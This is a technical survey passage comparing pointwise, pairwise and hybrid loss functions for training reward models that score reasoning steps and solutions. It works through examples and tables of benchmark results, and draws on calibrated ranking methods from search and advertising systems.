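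The PRISM method uses pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. To compare losses, the PRISM paper trains an existing scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, further on identical steps, once with cross-entropy and once with a Bradley–Terry pairwise loss. On PRMBench, a test of step scoring, the original scorer accepted 69.3 per cent of the faulty steps. Cross-entropy lowered this to 67.3 per cent and the pairwise loss to 61.8 per cent, with 724 fewer false positives than cross-entropy.

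This looks like a win for ranking on a metric that suits pointwise training. But a scorer that lowered all its scores by the same amount would also accept fewer faulty steps. It would reject more correct ones, and its order would not change. A pairwise loss does nothing to prevent such a shift, and the matched comparison includes no false-negative rate, the share of correct steps that the scorer rejects. The paper's other runs show both rates:

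| Training | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Cross-entropy, enlarged data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Full PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The enlarged data include correct steps that come too early in a solution, and PRISM treats these as wrong next steps. Full PRISM also orders the pairs from easy to hard, so the last two rows differ in more than the loss. Part of its lower false-positive rate comes from stricter scoring, but some probably comes from better separation of right and wrong steps, because full PRISM had a better trade-off between false positives and false negatives than the original scorer over a range of cut-offs. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either.

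Agrawal and colleagues accept more false negatives because they expect them to do less harm in best-of-N. Their proof uses a scorer that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of sampled paths that are right, f the false-positive rate and g the false-negative rate. When N is large, at least one path will almost certainly pass, and the chance that the chosen path is right approaches

p(1 − g) / [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f]

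If f is zero, the limit is 1 for any g below 1, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. If f is above zero, false negatives also lower the limit. If half the paths are right and the step-level rates above applied to whole paths, the limit would be 58 per cent for the original scorer and 65 per cent for full PRISM. It would be 67 per cent if PRISM had kept the original false-negative rate. In this example, the drop in false positives raised the limit by more than the rise in false negatives lowered it, though that rise also increased the number of samples needed.

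### Three losses on one architecture

An experiment with both kinds of pointwise loss gave different results. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) propose a scorer that reads a solution's steps backwards as well as forwards in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. For comparison, they also trained ordinary forward-reading scorers on about 400,000 Math-Shepherd solutions, using cross-entropy, squared error and PQM's step-ranking loss, which trains a scorer to rate correct steps above incorrect ones in the same path.

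They repeated this with three base models and tested each scorer on 128 solutions per problem from three language models. The problems came from MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. The table gives best-of-N accuracy for the forward-reading scorers, averaged over the two problem sets, the three language models and values of N from 8 to 128.

| Base model of the scorer | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Step ranking |
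|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | 34.1% | 36.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.7% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Deepseek-Math-7B | 45.5% | 48.5% | 47.0% |

Ranking and squared error average almost the same, at 44.5 and 44.3 per cent, while cross-entropy averages 41.7. Of the 18 combinations of base model, language model and problem set, ranking was best in ten, squared error in seven and cross-entropy in one. Without the squared-error scorers, this experiment would have looked like a clear win for ranking over pointwise training. The HSRM and PRISM comparisons have no squared-error version, so they could be misleading in the same way.

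The result also changes with the base model. Ranking won five of six combinations with the smallest model, and squared error won five of six with the largest. The backward-reading addition did not reverse this. With it, the 7-billion-parameter scorers averaged 51.6 per cent for squared error, 50.0 for cross-entropy and 49.2 for ranking. All the scorers used a single training seed, so a difference of about a point could be chance.

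The paper calls the squared-error scorers' target only a "target reward", so it is unclear whether they learned from soft rollout values or from 0 and 1 labels. If the targets were 0 and 1, both losses trained classifiers, and squared error's lead over cross-entropy came from the shape of the loss. When a scorer gives 0.99 to a step labeled 0, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. Rollouts mislabel some steps, so a loss that limits the penalty for contradicting a label could help.

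The ranking loss has a less direct advantage in best-of-N accuracy here than in HSRM, because it orders steps within one path, while selection compares the lowest step scores of different paths. Adding a constant to every step score in a path would leave the loss unchanged but could change which path is selected.

The three losses finished in a different order on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first faulty step in a solution or recognize that there is none. It uses an F1 score, which is high only if the scorer does both well. Cross-entropy, the worst of the three at choosing paths, did best here. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the base, it averaged 28.7 over the benchmark's four parts, compared with 23.8 for ranking and 21.3 for squared error. Squared error did best on the grade-school problems, with 50.7, but scored only 5.4 on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH.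 Finding the first error means accepting or rejecting each step, so it depends on where the scores fall relative to a cut-off.

### Judging two solutions at once

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares pairwise and pointwise training for a language model that checks its own code. "Pairwise" here refers to the model's input. The model reads two solutions together and scores each from 1 to 10, whereas a pointwise verifier reads one solution at a time.

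Showing a verifier two solutions at once helps even without extra training. In one example, a pointwise verifier gave 12 of 16 solutions the maximum score and picked one that was too slow for large inputs. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B rose from 66.1 to 73.3 per cent when the model scored solutions in pairs instead of individually, using the same scale.

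The training reward is pointwise even though the input is a pair. After rescaling the model's scores to lie between 0 and 1, Singh and colleagues compare each score s with that solution's own label q, which is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 otherwise:

reward = 1 − |s − q| if |s − q| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

The verifier receives the average reward for the two solutions. Without the threshold of 0.2, it learned to score every solution 0.5, so its scores were useless for choosing between them.

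The arithmetic shows why 0.5 is a safe answer but not an especially good one. Suppose a solution has probability p of being right. Without the threshold, the expected reward is

ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)

If p is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 for every score s, but a score of 1 earns either 1 or 0, while a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. If p is 0.7, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, so an extreme score is better. Early in training, though, the verifier can barely distinguish good code from bad, so it gains little from extreme scores, and a steady reward may be easier to learn from than a noisy one. The threshold removes the steady reward, because a score of 0.5 now earns nothing whether the code is right or wrong.

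The threshold makes calibration worse. If p is 0.7, a score of 0.7 also earns nothing, and the best score is 1. A reward based on squared error, 1 − (s − q)², would have its highest expected value at s = 0.7. Singh and colleagues' reward therefore suits a system that has to choose a solution, but not one that uses the score as a probability. Even without a threshold, a Bradley–Terry reward would have discouraged giving every solution the same score, because equal scores don't separate a correct solution from an incorrect one.

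Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct both ways, then had each version write 16 solutions per problem and choose one. On LiveCodeBench-v5, another set of programming problems, the pairwise version scored 53.9 per cent and the pointwise version 47.4. This gap reflects more than the training objective, because the pairwise version also judged pairs at test time, in a tournament of 32 comparisons, and judging pairs raised even the untrained model's score on this benchmark by 4.3 points. The pairwise version also wrote better solutions. On CodeContests, it led by about 6 points before selection and 7.3 points after.

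### When should pairing help?

Lee and colleagues ask when turning numerical labels into pairs is provably better. Results are also mixed outside language models. In earlier experiments on Atari games, for example, neither preferences nor regression on the players' returns consistently produced better play.

In this setting, each of n problems has k sampled paths, and each path has a noisy numerical score q. Regression minimizes the ordinary squared error between the predicted score s and q. For two paths A and B, the pairwise method minimizes the squared error between s(A) − s(B) and q(A) − q(B). Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one uses the size of the gap between the two noisy scores.

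Squared differences are closely related to the split between gaps and level in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's formula. In the same notation, for a problem with k paths,

sum over pairs of (e(i) − e(j))² = k × sum over paths of (e(i) − ē)²

For scorer X in the train problem, both sides equal 0.2112. Training on all the pairs is therefore the same as training on squared error without the level term.

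The main assumption is that a reference score has two parts:

q = f(problem, path) + b(problem) + noise

The scorer must be able to represent f, which describes how paths differ, but it doesn't need to represent b, a shift shared by all paths for one problem, such as the problem's difficulty.

A small example shows how the shift can distort regression. Suppose a scorer's only input is the number of steps in a path, and an easy problem and a hard problem each have two paths.

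| Problem | Steps | q | Regression | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Easy | 4 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 6 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 8 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Within each problem, the longer path is better. But hard problems have longer paths and lower scores, so the regression line falls by 0.13 per step and picks the wrong path both times. Training on score differences within each problem removes the effect of difficulty, so the fitted line rises by 0.05 per step and picks the right path both times. More problems of the same kind would not correct the regression. However, the ranking scores in the last column can't serve as estimates of success, because they are highest on the hard problem.

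The first theorem covers a scorer chosen from a finite list of candidates. It bounds the average of (e − ē)² on new problems. Leaving out constants and a factor that grows slowly with the length of the list, the bounds are

regression: ε + (F² + FR)/n + σ²/(nk)

differences: F²/n + (σ² + FR)/(nk)

Here F is the largest score a candidate can give, R is the largest possible reference score and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The smallest mean squared error any candidate can reach is ε, which is 0.04 in the example. This term doesn't shrink with more data, and it appears only in the bound for regression. Pairing also divides the FR term by the total number of paths, not just the number of problems. This matters when the shift makes reference scores much larger than the differences the scorer has to learn. The F²/n term remains in both bounds because extra paths for problems already in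 the data provide little information about new problems.

These are upper limits on the error, so a larger limit for regression doesn't prove that it will do worse. Lee and colleagues also construct a case where regression fails and training on differences almost always finds the best choice, given enough problems.

For linear scorers, neither method always wins. If the scorer can represent the shift, ε is zero and fitting the level does not hurt regression. It can even help when the paths for one problem seldom differ in the feature that determines their quality. Regression can still learn about that feature by comparing different problems, while the pairwise method has few useful comparisons.

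A simulation with 200 problems and eight choices per problem shows both effects. It measures *regret*, the value lost by taking the choice scored highest instead of the best one. In one setting, choices differed from the usual one for their problem in the important feature only 2 per cent of the time. Regression's regret was then 0.004 lower than ranking's with no shift, and 0.25 higher with the largest shift. When the choices never differed in that feature, regression's regret was lower by between 0.57 and 0.84, because the differences between choices contained only noise.

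The number of paths also matters. In a test on real text, Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on a language model's hidden states, using 800 prompts from chat, mathematics and coding data and numerical labels from three existing reward models. With at least 64 labelled responses per prompt, the pairwise method had clearly lower regret than the pointwise baseline, which was true regression, for all three reward models. At 512 responses, its regret was 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent lower. Regret measures only the choice within a prompt, so it too ignores the level of the scores.

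### Does the theory fit the experiments?

The HelpSteer experiments of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski are the closest match because they removed the level term from squared error. With only a few answers per prompt, this slightly improved the order of answers on HelpSteer but worsened it on HelpSteer2. That agrees with the finding that pairing needs many answers per prompt, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

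HSRM also meets the conditions under which pairing should help, with a very small scorer and 64 paths per problem. Ranking clearly won on GSM8K. But HSRM used Bradley–Terry and cross-entropy losses, which the theory doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for logistic losses.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, squared error overtook ranking with the largest base model. This may be because a larger model is better at recognizing a problem's difficulty, which would make ε smaller and remove the main reason for pairing. But their ranking loss cancels a constant for each path, not for each problem, and three base models from different families are a weak test of the effect of size.

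rStar-Math's pairs fit the assumption better. The difficulty of finishing a given partial solution affects all its possible next steps, and comparing those steps removes much of that effect. The removal is complete only if difficulty adds the same amount to every score, which is unlikely for success rates. On an easy problem, a slip might lower the rate from 0.9 to 0.4. On a problem the language model can almost never solve, the same slip can hardly lower the rate at all. Lee and colleagues list testing this assumption on language models as future work.

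They also tried a hybrid objective in the simulation, a weighted sum of the ordinary squared error and the squared error of differences. They split the problems into five folds for cross-validation and chose the weight with the lowest average held-out error in the differences. The chosen weight favoured regression when there was no shift and moved towards differences as the shift grew. Regret stayed close to that of the better single loss as long as the choices for a problem sometimes differed in the important feature. When they never did, the hybrid did worse than regression, because the held-out differences contained no information about that feature.

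## Why is it hard to train one score on both objectives?

The hybrid loss that Lee and colleagues simulated adds the squared error of the scores to the squared error of their differences. Both terms reach a minimum when every predicted score equals its reference score. But the most common ranking loss, Bradley–Terry, can conflict with regression. If the label records only that A is better than B, this loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so training pushes the scores further apart even when the gap already matches the reference.

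### How the two losses clash

Paths A and B of the train problem have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose the scorer can give them any two numbers. A hybrid objective with weight α on the pointwise term is

loss = α × ½[(s(A) − 0.9)² + (s(B) − 0.6)²] + (1 − α) × [−ln σ(s(A) − s(B))]

Set α to 0.5, so that the two terms have equal weight, and write Δ for the gap s(A) − s(B). At the minimum, the two terms pull equally hard in opposite directions on each path:

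s(A) − 0.9 = 1 − σ(Δ)

0.6 − s(B) = 1 − σ(Δ)

Adding the two lines gives Δ − 0.3 = 2[1 − σ(Δ)], which has the solution Δ ≈ 0.88. A therefore gets 1.19 and B gets 0.31. The order is right, but the gap is almost three times the true one. A's score is above the top of the teacher's scale, and B's is below 0.5, the reference score of path C, which has the wrong answer. A system with a cut-off of 0.55 would reject B.

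The two scores still average 0.75, so for this pair the objectives conflict only over the gap between the scores. Keeping the scores between 0 and 1 doesn't remove the conflict, since A would stop at 1 and B at 0.27.

Changing α changes the size of the distortion. The gap that minimizes the loss is 0.39 for α = 0.9 and 2.16 for α = 0.1, and it equals 0.3 only for α = 1, which is plain regression. More data of the same kind would not help, because the loss has its minimum at the wrong gap.

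### Two ways to make the losses agree

One solution is to replace the hard label with a soft preference target. Instead of treating A as the certain winner, the developer sets the probability that A wins to the logistic function of the true gap:

t = σ(0.9 − 0.6) = σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574

loss = −[t ln σ(Δ) + (1 − t) ln(1 − σ(Δ))]

The gradient of this loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − t, which is zero only at Δ = 0.3. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 now minimize both terms for any α.

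The ranking term still affects training away from the minimum. Near the minimum, it is roughly 0.12(Δ − 0.3)² plus a constant. Half the squared error already adds 0.25(Δ − 0.3)² for the same error in the gap, so with equal weights the hybrid penalizes that error about one and a half times as heavily as regression does. It does not change the penalty on errors in the level. This makes it closely related to Lee and colleagues' hybrid.

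To strengthen the effect, a developer can divide both gaps by a *temperature* τ before applying the logistic function. With τ = 0.1, the target rises to σ(3) ≈ 0.95 and the extra penalty becomes about 18 times larger, but the best gap is still 0.3.

The other solution is a hinge loss with a margin no larger than the true gap. With m = 0.2, the hinge loss is zero at scores of 0.9 and 0.6, so it doesn't change them. A margin of 0.5 would move the best scores to 1.0 and 0.5.

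A single margin for all pairs can work for some but distort the scores of others. The true gap between B and C is only 0.1. With m = 0.2 for all six pairs and equal weights, the best scores for the four paths are 0.9, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.1, which puts B 0.05 too high and C 0.05 too low. Developers can avoid this by setting each pair's margin from its own reference scores or by leaving out pairs whose reference scores differ by less than the margin. At least one scorer for reasoning paths combines a hinge loss with the Huber loss.

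The two losses can conflict during training even when the same scores minimize both. Suppose the scorer gives A 0.70 and B 0.55. A's lead of 0.15 is smaller than the margin m = 0.2, so the hinge loss pushes B's score down, while regression pushes it up because it is already too low. The conflict ends once A's score has risen enough for the lead to reach 0.2.

Both solutions use the size of the true gap, so they need reference scores for both paths and not just a comparison.

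### Scores, odds and mismatched labels

The size of the conflict also depends on whether the ranking loss uses the score or the raw output it is computed from. A model that gives scores between 0 and 1 usually computes a raw output z, then applies the sigmoid function to get the score s = σ(z). The raw output is the log-odds of the score, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to z = 2.20 and 0.6 to z = 0.41. The gap between A and B is therefore 0.3 in scores but 1.79 in log-odds.

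If the developer uses cross-entropy for the pointwise term and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the raw outputs, with a hard label and equal weights, the scores that minimize the combined loss are about 0.95 and 0.55. These are much closer to the true values than 1.19 and 0.31. The Bradley–Terry gradient is only 0.14 at a gap of 1.79, compared with 0.43 at a gap of 0.3.

In one case the conflict disappears altogether. Let 0.9 and 0.6 be the chances that paths like A and like B turn out to be right, and make pairs only from checked answers. A right path of the first kind then meets a wrong path of the second kind with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs has its minimum at a gap of

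ln(0.36 / 0.06) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

which is exactly the gap that cross-entropy training gives. This works only if the outcomes are independent and every pair has the same weight. But it shows that the clash comes from recording a graded difference as a certain win.

The problem is harder when the labels come from different sources. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, the matching gap in log-odds is 1.39, not 1.79. A temperature could reconcile the two numbers for this pair, but a single temperature will fit all pairs only if people's log-odds are always proportional to the gap in the reference scores.

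The label sources may even measure different things. An answer check gives both A and B a 1, while a person would probably prefer A because it includes the working. No loss function can make a single score equal for the two paths and higher for A. The developer has to choose which label the score should follow, or give the network a separate output for each label.

### No neutral weight

Equal weights don't give the regression and ranking losses equal influence. If the regression loss is half the squared error, the size of its gradient on a path's score equals the error in that score. Suppose path A should rank above path B, and A scores 0.7 against a target of 0.9 while B scores 0.6. The regression gradient on A's score then has size 0.2, and the Bradley–Terry ranking gradient has size 0.475, a little over twice as large. Later in training, A might be only 0.02 too low and the gap between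 A and B close to 0.3. The regression gradient is then 0.02, while the ranking gradient is still about 0.43, more than twenty times as large. A fixed weight that balances the two losses early in training therefore lets ranking dominate later.

The balance between the two losses also depends on the size of the group. With four paths per problem, each path belongs to three pairs, but with 64 it belongs to 63. Summing the losses over pairs therefore gives ranking far more influence in the larger group than averaging them does. The scale of the scores also affects the balance. If the teacher model rated paths from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, squared errors would be a hundred times larger, with no change in the quality of the labels.

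Developers usually have to find the weight between the two objectives by trial. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, tried thirteen weights between 0.001 and 0.999, each at two learning rates, for each of their search-ranking models. Training that many versions is practical for a network with three hidden layers but takes a lot of compute for a scorer built from a large language model.

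A search over weights also needs a rule for choosing the winner, since the version of a scorer that orders paths best may not have the most accurate values. Bai and colleagues chose their pointwise model by its cross-entropy on validation data and their hybrids by how well they ordered items. This is a reasonable way to show how each method performs at its intended task, but it can understate how well the pointwise model orders items and how accurate the hybrids' values are. The researchers also plotted the results of every setting on both metrics, which avoids choosing a single winner. Someone building a scorer must still choose one, for example the version that orders paths best among those with acceptable calibration error.

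### When the gap is mostly chance

The soft target and the hinge margin both assume that the true gap is known. With Monte Carlo value estimates, the gap is itself a noisy measurement. If a step's true success rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from n continuations is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 8, the standard error of one estimate is 0.18. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is √2 times as large, or 0.25. A measured gap of 0.25, or two successes out of eight, is therefore common between two equally good steps.

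The worse of two steps can easily get the higher estimate. If two steps have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and each is given eight continuations, the better step gets the higher estimate about 56 per cent of the time, the two tie 18 per cent of the time, and the worse step gets the higher estimate 25 per cent of the time. If the developer drops the ties, 31 per cent of the remaining pairs have the wrong label.

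Regression copes with this better than hard-label ranking does. Soft labels are right on average, so noise slows regression down but doesn't move its minimum. The Bradley–Terry loss has its minimum where the gap matches the odds of winning:

ln(0.563 / 0.255) ≈ 0.79

The two steps' true log-odds differ by 0.41. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss would give their scores the same gap if each label came from a single continuation per step, but with eight continuations the score gap nearly doubles. As the number of continuations increases, the better step wins more reliably and the score gap grows without limit. The spread of the scores therefore depends on the number of continuations used for each label as well as on the quality of the steps.

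A soft target is less affected because the logistic function is nearly linear over gaps this small, so overestimates and underestimates of the gap nearly cancel. A hinge loss with margin m = 0.2 would widen the true gap of 0.1 to 0.2, but no further.

Keeping only pairs with large measured gaps, as rStar-Math did, removes many of the false pairs. The estimates for two equally good steps with p = 0.5 differ by 0.5 or more only 8 per cent of the time. However, this filter also removes most pairs with a modest but real difference. Reducing the standard error of a difference to 0.05, so that a gap of 0.1 stands out, would take 200 continuations for each step.

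Pairs made from rollout values also add no information beyond those values. A ranking term on these pairs can shift training toward fitting the differences between values rather than the values themselves, which may help selection. But it can't correct a bad estimate, because the regression and ranking terms both use that estimate. Comparisons from people or a teacher model do add new evidence.

### Remedies from search and advertising

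Search engines and advertising systems had the same problem years before reasoning scorers did. An advertising platform needs a ranking to put the best advertisement first, but it also needs the probability of a click, which it multiplies by the advertiser's bid.

Sculley (2010), in *Combined regression and ranking*, proposed a simple way to train on both. At each step of training, the program decides at random whether to draw a single example and make a regression update or draw a pair and make a ranking update. If it picks a single example with probability α, the average update is

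α × (regression gradient) + (1 − α) × (ranking gradient)

This is the gradient of the weighted sum, but the program never has to compute all the pairs, and 64 paths for one problem can give up to 2,016 of them. Sculley had already found, in *Large Scale Learning to Rank*, that sampling pairs cut training time by orders of magnitude with no observable loss in ranking quality. RDocumentation's page for *sofia*, an R version of his software, lists 0.5 as the default probability of a ranking update.

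The combined method often did as well as pure regression on regression metrics and as well as pure ranking on ranking metrics. It sometimes improved regression for rare events. Random sampling reduces the compute needed to train the combined method, but it doesn't move the minimum of the combined loss, so any conflict between the two losses remains.

#### Changing the ranking loss

Bai and colleagues attack the conflict directly. Their starting point is a common hybrid of cross-entropy with a listwise softmax loss, which trains the scorer to give each item its proper share of the total after exponentiating the raw outputs. If P is an item's true chance of a click, the minimum of each loss is at

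cross-entropy: z = ln P − ln(1 − P)

softmax: z = ln P + a constant shared by the whole list

The best scores under cross-entropy and softmax differ by ln(1 − P), which is close to zero when P is small. For items with click rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the best gap between scores is 0.70 under cross-entropy and 0.69 under softmax. For paths A and B, where P is 0.9 and 0.6, the gaps are 1.79 and 0.41. Adding the softmax loss to cross-entropy would therefore shrink the gap of 1.79, while adding a hard-label Bradley–Terry loss would widen it.

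The remedy is to compute the shares from the predicted probabilities instead of the exponentials:

ranking loss = −(1 / C) × Σ q(i) ln[s(i) / Σ s(j)], where C = Σ q(j)

The new ranking loss is lowest when each path's share of the total score equals its share of the total reference score. For A, B, C and D, these shares are 0.43, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.05. Scores equal to the reference scores therefore minimize both the ranking loss and cross-entropy. Halving those scores would keep the ranking loss at its minimum but increase cross-entropy, so cross-entropy determines the scale.

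Bai and colleagues compared the losses on three public search datasets that label each document relevant or not. In the table, "order" is NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that gives most credit for relevant documents near the top. Log loss is the average cross-entropy, and lower is better. The second row is a model trained only to rank. After training, Platt scaling converts its scores to probabilities by fitting one logistic curve.

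| Training | Web30K, order | Web30K, log loss | Yahoo, order | Yahoo, log loss | Istella, order | Istella, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.4626 | 0.5996 | 0.6852 | 0.4296 | 0.6560 | 0.0612 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.4578 | 0.6103 | 0.6993 | 0.5036 | 0.6839 | 0.0628 |
| Cross-entropy + softmax | 0.4665 | 0.6239 | 0.7008 | 0.4626 | 0.6861 | 0.0643 |
| Cross-entropy + compatible loss | 0.4680 | 0.6031 | 0.7050 | 0.4187 | 0.6900 | 0.0634 |

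The compatible hybrid gives the best order on all three datasets, though most of its lead over cross-entropy comes simply from adding a ranking term. On Istella, the ordinary softmax term raises the order score by 0.030, and compatibility adds another 0.004. Compatibility improves the values more clearly, lowering log loss relative to the ordinary hybrid by 9 per cent on Yahoo, 3 per cent on Web30K and 1 per cent on Istella. The share of relevant documents is 78 per cent on Yahoo, 49 per cent on Web30K and under 4 per cent on Istella, so the benefit grows with P, as the formula predicts. Three datasets are too few to confirm the pattern, but it is encouraging for reasoning paths, which often have high success rates.

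In an offline test on YouTube's search system, both hybrids ordered results better than cross-entropy alone, by similar amounts. The ordinary hybrid raised log loss by 0.13 per cent and the compatible one by 0.03 per cent. The weight on the ranking term was just 0.001. In a live test, the compatible version increased clicks from search by 0.66 per cent, and YouTube adopted it.

In *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that two losses can be compatible even if they have different minima. They point out that regularization, a standard penalty on large parameters, also has a different minimum from the main loss and still helps. They look at gradients instead. Both cross-entropy and the pairwise loss always push the score up for an item with a click and down for an item without one.

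This is true of each labelled example, but the pushes can still conflict when the scorer can't distinguish between examples. Suppose five similar items each have a score of 0.2 and one of them gets a click. Cross-entropy pushes the clicked item up by 0.8 and the other four down by 0.2 each, so its pushes cancel. The ranking pushes may not cancel at that score. The argument from gradients also fails for soft labels. If A's reference score is 0.9 and its predicted score is 0.95, regression pushes the prediction down while a hard-label ranking loss pushes it up. Bai and colleagues' comparison of minima is therefore the better guide for reasoning-path scorers with soft labels.

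#### Giving the scorer two outputs

Sheng, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, keep the standard probability but give the network more freedom. Their model, JRC, has one output for a click and another for no click. In terms of reasoning paths, call them r for right and w for wrong. The predicted score is

s = σ(r − w)

Cross-entropy trains this score in the usual way. The ranking term compares each output with the same output of other items in the group:

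for a right path i: −ln[exp r(i) / Σ exp r(j)]

for a wrong path i: −ln[exp w(i) / Σ exp w(j)]

Adding the same number to a path's r and w changes the ranking term but not the path's probability. This extra freedom eases the conflict between the two objectives. But the final order depends only on r − w, so part of any improvement in the ranking term may come from changes that don't affect that order.

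JRC can also train on groups in which every path has the same label, which an ordinary pairwise loss has to skip. If all four paths in a group are wrong, the ranking term is smallest when their w outputs are equal, so it smooths the predictions within the group. Only the cross-entropy term trains the model to score all four as bad.

Sheng and colleagues tested JRC on Alibaba's advertising data, with 1.8 billion training examples. "Order" here is the share of clicked–unclicked pairs in which the clicked ad scores higher, computed for each user and then averaged.

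| Training | Order | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.6642 | 0.3005 | 0.0021 |
| Listwise ranking only | 0.6714 | 3.1603 | 0.4884 |
| Cross-entropy + pairwise loss | 0.6673 | 0.3004 | 0.0024 |
| JRC, grouped by training batch | 0.6654 | 0.3006 | 0.0029 |
| JRC, grouped by user session | 0.6705 | 0.3004 | 0.0018 |

Ranking alone gives the best order, but its values are useless as probabilities. JRC keeps most of that ranking quality and has the lowest calibration error if it compares advertisements that one user saw in the same short session. If it compares whatever is in the same training batch, most of the gain disappears. The pairwise hybrid in the table also used sessions, so the difference between it and the last row reflects the design of the loss.

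On two public datasets, Avazu and Taobao, JRC also ranked items better and had lower log loss than a plain hybrid. On Avazu, plain cross-entropy still had the lowest calibration error, 0.0042 against 0.0065 for JRC. The best weight on the pointwise term, α, varied greatly. Sheng and colleagues used about 0.99 for Avazu and 0.5 for Taobao.

#### When right answers are rare

Lin and colleagues give a different reason to add a ranking loss, which is that it can make the pointwise loss easier to minimize. For an item without a click, the gradient of cross-entropy, s − q, equals the predicted probability. If clicks are rare, this gradient might be only 0.02.

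The pairwise gradient on the same item is the average of σ(z⁻ − z⁺) over the clicked items, where z⁻ and z⁺ are the raw outputs for the unclicked and clicked items. If a clicked item has a predicted probability of 0.10, the gradient from that pair is 0.155, nearly eight times as large. The pairwise gradient is larger whenever the clicked items have predicted probabilities below one half, because z⁺ is then negative.

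To test this, Lin and colleagues used Criteo, a public dataset of advertising clicks, and reduced the weight of the clicks until they made up an effective 3.3 per cent of the data. Training on a hybrid of cross-entropy and a pairwise loss gave a lower cross-entropy than training on cross-entropy alone, even on the training data, so the ranking term had helped the optimization and not merely prevented overfitting. As clicks became rarer, the hybrid's reduction in test cross-entropy grew from 0.045 to 0.168 per cent. At the sparsest setting, lowering α from 1 to 0.7 improved both metrics, but much lower values made both worse again.

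The explanation is less certain than the result. Each unclicked item has a small gradient, but there are many such items. If 2 of 100 items are clicked and every prediction is 0.02, the clicked items push predictions up with a total gradient of 1.96, and the unclicked items push them down by the same amount. A ranking term adds a stronger signal for telling individual items apart. Lin and colleagues got a similar benefit without any ranking loss by using focal loss, which puts more weight on badly classified examples, so the benefit may not depend on learning the order of items.

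They also compared several hybrids on the same data:

| Training | Order (share of pairs) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.81321 | 0.12152 |
| + pairwise loss | 0.81398 | 0.12131 |
| + softmax loss | 0.81351 | 0.12152 |
| + Bai and colleagues' compatible loss | 0.81349 | 0.12141 |
| JRC | 0.81355 | 0.12146 |

The plain pairwise hybrid performs best in this test, although JRC had beaten it in Sheng and colleagues' tests. In each of the three papers, the method the paper proposes or analyses did best, which is a reason for caution about the smaller differences. In all three, some hybrid orders items better than cross-entropy alone. The compatible loss also gives a lower log loss than the softmax hybrid, both in this test and in Bai and colleagues' own.

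Tencent put the pairwise hybrid into its live advertising system with α = 0.9. In one part of WeChat, the value of goods sold through ads rose 0.70 per cent over a month-long test.

#### Keeping two models

*Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker* (Hallman) describes an eBay system that avoids joint training by keeping the pointwise and pairwise models separate. A small logistic regression combines the pointwise model's score and the pairwise model's rank into a new probability. It uses the rank because the pairwise model's scores have no meaning on their own. This improved click and purchase rates in live use without reducing advertising revenue. The drawbacks for reasoning paths would be that both scorers must run on every path and that a partial path has no stable rank until the other candidates exist.

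### What carries over to groups of reasoning paths

The natural group for a ranking term is the set of paths written for one problem. Sheng and colleagues' comparison of sessions and batches supports this choice, since an overly broad group mixes in differences unrelated to the items. For paths, the main such difference is problem difficulty. Training software that shuffles paths from all problems together would have to be changed to keep each problem's paths in the same batch, as Alibaba had to do with its sessions.

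The argument about rare clicks also applies to hard problems. If 2 per cent of paths are right, cross-entropy gives each wrong path a small gradient, which a ranking term could strengthen. On easy problems, right paths are common and each of them gets the small gradient instead. A pairwise loss gives a right path a larger gradient than cross-entropy does if the wrong paths score above one half. But the ranking term needs both right and wrong paths in the group, and at a success rate of 2 per cent, even a group of 64 has no right path 27 per cent of the time. A scorer that compares paths only within a problem can't use the rest of the batch to fill this gap, whereas an advertising system can compare a click with thousands of other items in a batch.

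Bai and colleagues' loss accepts any reference score between 0 and 1, so it can use soft rollout values without converting them to hard labels. It too gets no training signal from a group whose reference scores are all zero, because C is then zero. JRC and the pairwise hybrids, as their developers tested them, take only hard labels.

Advertising has one close counterpart to a path scorer. *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to score whole trajectories, each of which records how an advertiser's budget runs down over a day. The training combines squared error on each trajectory's value with a pairwise objective and a penalty for giving similar trajectories very different scores. A second model then learns to generate trajectories that score well, constrained to stay close to the scorer's training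 data.

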